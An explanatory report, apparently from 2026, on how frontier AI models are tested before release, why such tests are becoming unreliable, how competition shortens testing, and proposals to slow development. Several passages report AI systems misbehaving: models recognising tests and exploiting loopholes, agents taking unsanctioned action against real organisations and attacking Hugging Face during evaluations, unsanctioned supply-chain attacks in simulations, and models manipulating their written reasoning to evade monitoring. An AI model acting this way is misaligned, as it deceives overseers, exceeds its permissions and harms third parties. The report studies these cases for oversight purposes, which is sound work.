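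Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the test requests are like those in real use. If all 3,000 were in English, but a tenth of real requests were in a language in which the model fails 2% of the time, that tenth alone would produce 20,000 failures in 10 million uses, twice the supposed maximum. A larger test in English would make the developer more confident without detecting these failures.

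Attackers make this worse because they search for requests that work. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but failures at a rate of 8.5% are not rare, especially for an attacker who can try again. However, the percentage is a poor estimate of how many attacks would succeed, because a developer can also monitor accounts and ban suspicious users.

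Tests of dangerous abilities have the same statistical problem, usually with far fewer trials. If a model fails to break into a network in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

### How tests wear out

A test is most informative when models pass part of it and fail the rest. Once they pass nearly all of it, the test is saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. This has happened to several hacking tests. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, the test on which forecasters had badly underestimated progress in 2025. On the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year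 later.

A nearly perfect score can also hide a weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 96.3% of its capture-the-flag tasks, up from 88.2% for the previous model. But Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that GPT-5.5 still struggled to decide which flaws were worth exploiting. Capture-the-flag tasks barely test this skill, because the designer has already decided which system the model should attack.

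Evaluators can build harder tests, but models improve while they are doing it. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, recently doubled about every 3.6 months. If a new set of tests takes six months to build, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Tasks that were three times too long for the best model when work on the test began would be about right for the best model by the time the test was ready, and soon too easy. To keep the test difficult for another year, the designers would have to plan for 18 months of progress, which is five doublings in task length, or a factor of 32. Starting from METR's recent figure of 27 hours, they would need tasks that take a person 864 hours, or more than 21 working weeks. Having several professionals do each task to measure how long it takes would itself take months and cost a great deal. METR notes in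 its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less.

The designers also have to guess the doubling time, and it keeps changing. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For a six-month project, designers would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth under the old estimate and 2.4-fold under the new one. Newer models then improved faster than the institute had projected.

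Open-ended tasks may stay useful as tests for longer because they have no perfect score, but people have to judge the results, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

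The institute tests models on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. At first no model could beat them, but within months models did. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
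| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the newer Mythos Preview. The headline improvement, from three successes to six, could easily be chance because each result comes from only ten attempts. The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below 78%.

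Zero Energy simulates the internal network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, explains that the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find routes that its designers didn't know about.

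Both Astra models did so without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for almost 60 runs at $168 each. Some news coverage contrasted the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

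The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to alarms. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage on a live network. The simulated network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

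An error in the institute's setup also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The Last Ones starts from a foothold too, so the error doesn't explain why a harder network fell so quickly. The error didn't make Zero Energy easy either, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same advantage. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In the next version, it plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start from a foothold.

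The institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' abilities, which may go well beyond what this network required. But the models could succeed less often against real companies, some of which have security teams working around the clock.

Researchers have started adding defenders to cyberattack tests that lacked them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits an AI attacker against AI defenders. The attacker starts with little more than the address of the entry point and has to discover the internal network itself. Tests like this should predict real attacks better, although their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

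*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, used real software and hardware. Irregular, the security company that ran it, graded the challenges as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so success against one hardened network does not mean a model can succeed against every difficult target.

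Oddly, both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings apparently don't match what is difficult for models. Bengio and colleagues report more generally that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. This makes it less reliable to give a model an easy task first and stop testing if it fails, because the model may be bad at that task and still good at the dangerous one.

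### Why testing before release has become less reliable

Models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, which makes the tests less reliable. Bengio and colleagues list this loss of reliability among the main developments of the past year and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. According to the press release carried by AAP, some models can also change their behaviour depending on which situation they recognise.

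If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, the assumption behind the rare-failure calculation fails. A clean result in 3,000 trials, or 30 million, would show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. This is worse than having too few trials, because the tester can't fix it by running more. The tester has to make the test harder to distinguish from real use, or find other evidence.

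Loopholes in a test usually make a model look more capable than it is. A model that cheats may get full marks on a hacking test without having hacked anything. But an evaluator who finds the cheating and gives the model zero may underestimate it, since it might have been able to complete the task properly. The cheating is also worth reporting, because a model that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other instructions.

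Bengio and colleagues don't claim that testing has become worthless, and they don't estimate how often a test has missed something for these reasons. Most results may still be roughly right. But developers are using these tests to justify increasingly important decisions while the results are becoming harder to interpret.

### What better tests have found

Even so, there is a good case that testing has improved enormously. In 2020, OpenAI's risk analysis for GPT-3 relied largely on watching internet forums and measuring which words the model used about different groups of people. Six years later, evaluators give a model hours in a simulated company to see whether it can steal the data. The need for such a test is new, since GPT-3 could not have done anything useful in one, but its realism is an achievement.

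These tests have found dangers before release. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It also broke out of the protected area in which a web browser runs untrusted code, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. These results are more direct evidence of danger than an exam score.

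Developers have also acted when a test left them unsure. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its policy, and that it had therefore expanded its safeguard testing and its security controls. Several companies likewise responded to doubtful results in 2025 by adding safeguards against biological weapons. Treating doubt as a reason for caution partly makes up for the weaknesses of the tests.

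Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger avoids waiting, but it may also block legitimate work by biologists and security researchers. And if no test can rule out the danger for any new model, testing won't help the developer decide which models need the strictest safeguards.

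### How far to trust the results for different dangers

Tests are most valid for cyber risk. Attackers work on computers, so a tester can reproduce much of a real attack, repeat it cheaply and see clearly whether it succeeded. There is now strong evidence that the best models can find and exploit security flaws without human help. The evidence on how many organisations they could harm is much weaker, because that depends on the defenders, the safeguards and which targets attackers choose.

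Cyber tests of closed models also give some warning about open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, companies will have roughly half a year after a dangerous result from a closed model to improve their defences before anyone can download a similar model. But the institute cautions that the finding doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

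Written tests of biological risk are fairly good evidence that a model can give expert advice on an experiment, but poor evidence that a novice could carry it out with the model's help. Laboratory trials measure practical help directly, but they are slow, expensive and small. In the trial of novices, only about four people with language models and five without completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Its result is evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about today's models.

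Open-weight biological models pose a further problem because people can modify them after release. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the pretraining data. The filtering was effective, but fine-tuning might undo it. A tester who examined only the published version could correctly find that it lacked a dangerous ability, and someone else might later restore that ability.

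Tests are least valid for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't easily stop it. To assess this risk, testers have to know both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do without being told to. They may misjudge its inclinations if it behaves differently in tests.

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra's safety is mixed. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI found that the model was far less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. But in September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be correct, since they concern different behaviour in different settings, but either one alone would give readers the wrong impression of the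 model.

Some of the most worrying discoveries have come from tests designed for other purposes. The institute was running a routine cyber evaluation when it discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident and changed the security of its evaluations.

Better access to a company doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. METR had unusually deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This speedup is relevant to loss of control because people may struggle to supervise the faster research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing that evidence would have let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but they might well have disagreed about the answer too.

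## How competition shortens testing, and attempts to slow development

Thorough testing takes time, and a company that waits for the results may see a rival release a model first. Competition therefore affects how carefully developers assess their models, though people disagree about how much.

### From larger models to faster releases

Between 2019 and 2022 developers competed mainly on size. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train language models, announced a model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, over five times as many as GPT-2. Google passed it with T5 that October, Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May. Chinese institutions joined in 2021. Huawei announced a model with up to 200 billion parameters in April, and in June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse model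 with 1.75 trillion, slightly more than Google's Switch-C. Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a dense model with 530 billion parameters that October. DeepMind announced Gopher in December, and Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

Few of these models were products, so a developer that came second lost some prestige but hardly any customers. This changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft added one to Bing the next day. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day in March, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot two days later.

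By 2026 new models were arriving every few months or faster. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in the spring, GPT-5.6 in the summer, GPT-6 Astra around the start of September and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and another generation by June. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work for GPT-4. A company that did the same in 2026 would probably have had an outdated product by the time it finished.

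### A mathematical model of a race

Long before ChatGPT, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out in *Racing to the Precipice* how much caution competitors would give up to win a race to build the first extremely powerful AI.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

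Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams go on cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost:

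s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. When µ is 2, differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution. With that µ and full enmity, five teams choose a safety level, s, of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, the formula gives 1, and there is no disaster.

The other results depend on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to µ = 2.

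| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every row of the table, but in other cases adding teams can lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more opponents.

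Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because it leads the strongest team to cut its precautions. When all capabilities are public, that team always wins, but it cuts just enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) would choose a safety level of 0.3 and cause a disaster 70% of the time.

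AI companies today are closest to the case in which capabilities are public, since anyone can try a rival's released model and compare test scores. American frontier companies are also rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the race model, a close race with good information is about the worst combination.

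This finding is a slight problem for anyone who wants more published capability evaluations, because companies also learn from them how far behind they are. But the finding concerns knowledge of capabilities, and information about a rival's safety practices could have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

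The model has one race with one prize, but real companies release one language model after another, and the loser of one round still has customers. More importantly, a disaster in the model hurts every team equally, whereas a company that releases a faulty product usually suffers more than its competitors.

Adding this loss lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 10% for the five hostile teams that don't know anyone's capability, when µ = 2. This assumes that a winner that causes a disaster also loses as much as success would have earned. Winning is then worth s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and each cut in precautions reduces the expected value of winning by twice as much as before. The teams stop cutting when (2s − 1)/µ = 2/n, which gives s = 0.9.

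Some failures do hurt companies financially. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value on the day the news spread. But investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's lead as much as to the mistake, so the loss could have taught Google's managers either to check more carefully or to hurry. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

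How much a harm hurts the company also depends on whether people can trace it back. If a chatbot invents facts in front of a journalist, everyone knows who made it. A small firm that loses its data to ransomware may never learn that a language model helped write the malicious code. And a catastrophe could easily do more damage than any company could pay for. So commercial self-interest probably gives companies a fairly good reason to test for embarrassing mistakes, but a poor reason to test for rare or hidden dangers.

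Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The racing model lacks this mechanism, which is plausible but rests on the account of someone with an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention the practice just to seem a good fit, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic leads on safety by racing to build more powerful models, which makes everyone else race too.

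### How long testers get

The best-known evidence that competition has shortened testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025, which Investing.com summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Eight people told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. They described the tests as less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. Testers had months to assess GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work.

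OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that turned out to match a top team of virologists on a written test. The company replied that its testing periods were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It said it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

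Eight people are a lot for a report of this kind, and employees who criticise a company have good reasons to stay anonymous. But readers can't tell which tests the eight worked on, whether they saw the whole process, or whether any of them had a grievance. Their testimony also doesn't establish that the faster tests missed anything. Software can put 10,000 requests to a model overnight, so some of what took weeks in 2022 might well take a day in 2025. But this kind of automation can't speed up a laboratory trial with novices or the slow exploration that turned up surprises in GPT-4.

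A similar dispute had arisen a year earlier, in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported employees' accounts that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Published documents give a more mixed picture. OpenAI's system cards and METR's evaluation reports state the following periods for some of OpenAI's models.

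| Model | Release | Period stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months of safety work by OpenAI, including outside experts |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts tested successive versions from early March to late June |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR had an early version for one week before release |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR had early versions for three weeks before release |
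| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR had access for about four weeks before release |

These periods measure different things, so the table doesn't prove that testing time fell from six months to one. Outside testers usually get a model late, after the company's staff have worked on it for some time. The last three rows are comparable, and the time increased across them. METR's three weeks with o3 don't contradict the Financial Times, because other testers may have had only days. METR said its work on o3 took a relatively short time, and it used only simple tools, so the model could probably have done better.

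OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, but outside experts kept testing it until late June, so their last findings came too late to affect the launch. Even a long testing period fails the criterion of time if much of it falls after the decision to release the model.

The evidence makes it likely that OpenAI tested some of its 2024 and 2025 models for much less time than GPT-4, partly because of launch dates. It gives weaker support to the claim that testing has kept getting shorter, and it covers only one company.

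### The attempts of 2026 to slow down

In 2026 many people inside the companies concluded that their company could not slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but would lose out if it were the only one to do so.

On July 28, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that it had 1,134 signatures at first, including those of chief executives and chief scientists. More people signed later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international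 coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter didn't call for a stop or even a pause. The modest request made it easier for competitors to sign the same letter, but it didn't commit any of them to act.

#### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI was the first of the large companies to slow its training. In July, its AI agents had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that some of this work had restarted by August 19, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

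OpenAI also began to monitor more of its training and testing, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the work it covers. This is a real example of the tradeoff that Armstrong and colleagues assume, in which precautions use resources that could have gone into getting ahead.

The pause came at a bad time commercially for OpenAI. Yicai cites reports that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that its revenue was $6.7 billion, far below the more than $11.5 billion that Anthropic had disclosed. The timing suggests that OpenAI cared about more than winning. But some sceptics suggested that developers could use safety as an excuse when a training run goes badly, and outsiders have little means of telling whether they are doing so. The pause also didn't stop OpenAI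 from beginning to offer its next model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the pause would affect later models.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Developers had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this was becoming less reliable because the newest models could manipulate that reasoning or do without it. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. But he also saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people will need them to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. It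 is at least uncomfortable, though defenders would also struggle if their models were weaker than the attackers'.

#### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was a worry that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet.

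The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In 2023, Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. The essay argued that with today's models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), though Jensen Huang of NVIDIA had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

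In November Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep up. Amodei said Anthropic might extend the period, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

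Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

### How much time the waits gain

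METR's 3.6-month doubling time can be used to estimate how much the time horizon could grow during a wait. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/110) over d days. That is 1.8-fold in 90 days, 1.5-fold in 60, 1.3-fold in 42 and 1.1-fold in 14. In 90 days, the best public models would go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of about 48 hours. In 14 days, they would reach about 29.5 hours.

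So a company that observes the 14-day wait does its research with a model that is, on average, only about 9% behind the trend. The difference could be larger on any particular day, because a company's models improve in steps.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used its model of AI progress to estimate how much the measures would delay more powerful AI. Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the waiting periods stay in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

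| Measure | Growth in time horizon over the same period | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 1.3-fold | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before research use | 1.1-fold | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | 1.5- to 1.8-fold | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

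The six-week delay slows progress less than the 14-day waiting period because Anthropic is postponing only one training run, and its other research continues in the meantime. Better methods and further training of existing models can make up most of the lost time. The waiting period applies to every new model, so the company always works with slightly weaker AI help, and each later model arrives a little later than it would have. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is somewhat too low.

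Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when AI would far surpass people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone that by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. This agrees with Lifland's estimates, but it is hardly independent support, since any error in the model would affect both. The group's forecasters have also tended to expect somewhat faster progress than has occurred. If progress is slower than the model assumes, the delays could be quite different.

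The value of a delay also depends on more than how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted to improve the security of its model's parameters and the model's alignment before training began. If it does that in six weeks, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive nearly as soon.

Larger delays would need stronger measures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an auditor check this. Companies would then limit the share they use to make models more capable. In the paper's illustration of a company without a limit, this share is 64%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting it to 15% from January 2027 would gain about a year.

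#### Fixed testing periods

Some proposals would set a minimum time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer's staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that involve many agents or very long tasks. Developers could continue to train the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

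This rule directly addresses the incentive in the racing model. If all developers have to wait equally long, none of them gets ahead by cutting its tests short. The rule would also apply before internal use, not just before public release. However, it doesn't ensure that developers use the time well, and ten days is far too short for a laboratory trial with human participants.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists a much stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. At the recent rate of growth measured by METR, those models would have less than a fifth of the newest models' time horizon.

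### Objections to slowing down

Many critics fear that a slowdown in America would help China, and Leavy (2026) makes this claim in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares part of this concern and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of a lead that size if Chinese developers kept up their speed.

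Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they can train their models on the output of American ones, or steal American methods, and would have less to copy. Amodei, in Mowshowitz's summary, answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both replies seem good enough to justify a wait of two or three months, but they don't justify the slowdown of many years that Lifland believes is necessary. Lifland accepts this, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

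American antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers would pay more for less. An agreement among developers to delay releasing their models might count as such a restriction, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Yet in a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers behind three of the strongest American AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed framework immediately. A company can avoid the legal problem by waiting on its own, as Anthropic is doing, but it then bears the whole commercial cost. A law requiring every developer to wait would remove both difficulties.

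The companies that are ahead might also use such a law to stay there. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and wants regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they would let government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and let the government block them. The waiting period would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would restrict the leaders first and give those behind them some time to catch up. Audits and mandatory risk assessments could instead favor the leaders, because a company with billions in revenue can afford them much more easily than a new competitor.

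## Deciding whether the results permit release

Once a company has its test results, it has to decide whether to release the model, often when a rival is about to release one too. Since 2023 the leading developers have tried to settle part of this decision in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards or pauses that particular test results require. A framework could meet the criterion of consequence, provided the company can't rewrite it when a result is inconvenient.

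### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for the danger that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people once connected to the right equipment.

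OpenAI runs automated tests on each model the framework covers and decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies. A High model needs tighter security against theft, and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, its rule is to "halt further development".

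The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one suicidal teenager harmful advice for months, so OpenAI's other policies have to deal with such cases.

Tests should give a warning before a model is dangerous, because building safeguards takes time. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, expressed this margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed for tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the compute at which a model became dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning in one test would have at most four-sixths of the dangerous amount by the next. This works only if abilities grow fairly steadily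 with compute, and a jump like the one from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 could use up the whole margin at once.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Version compared here | February 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might evade control |
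| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, such as its safety councils |
| If rivals are less careful | No general promise to pause alone | May lower safeguards, under conditions | May make its own measures depend on what others do |

In all three cases, people inside the company make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees those leaders, so the board can object, but nobody without a stake in the company's success has a veto.

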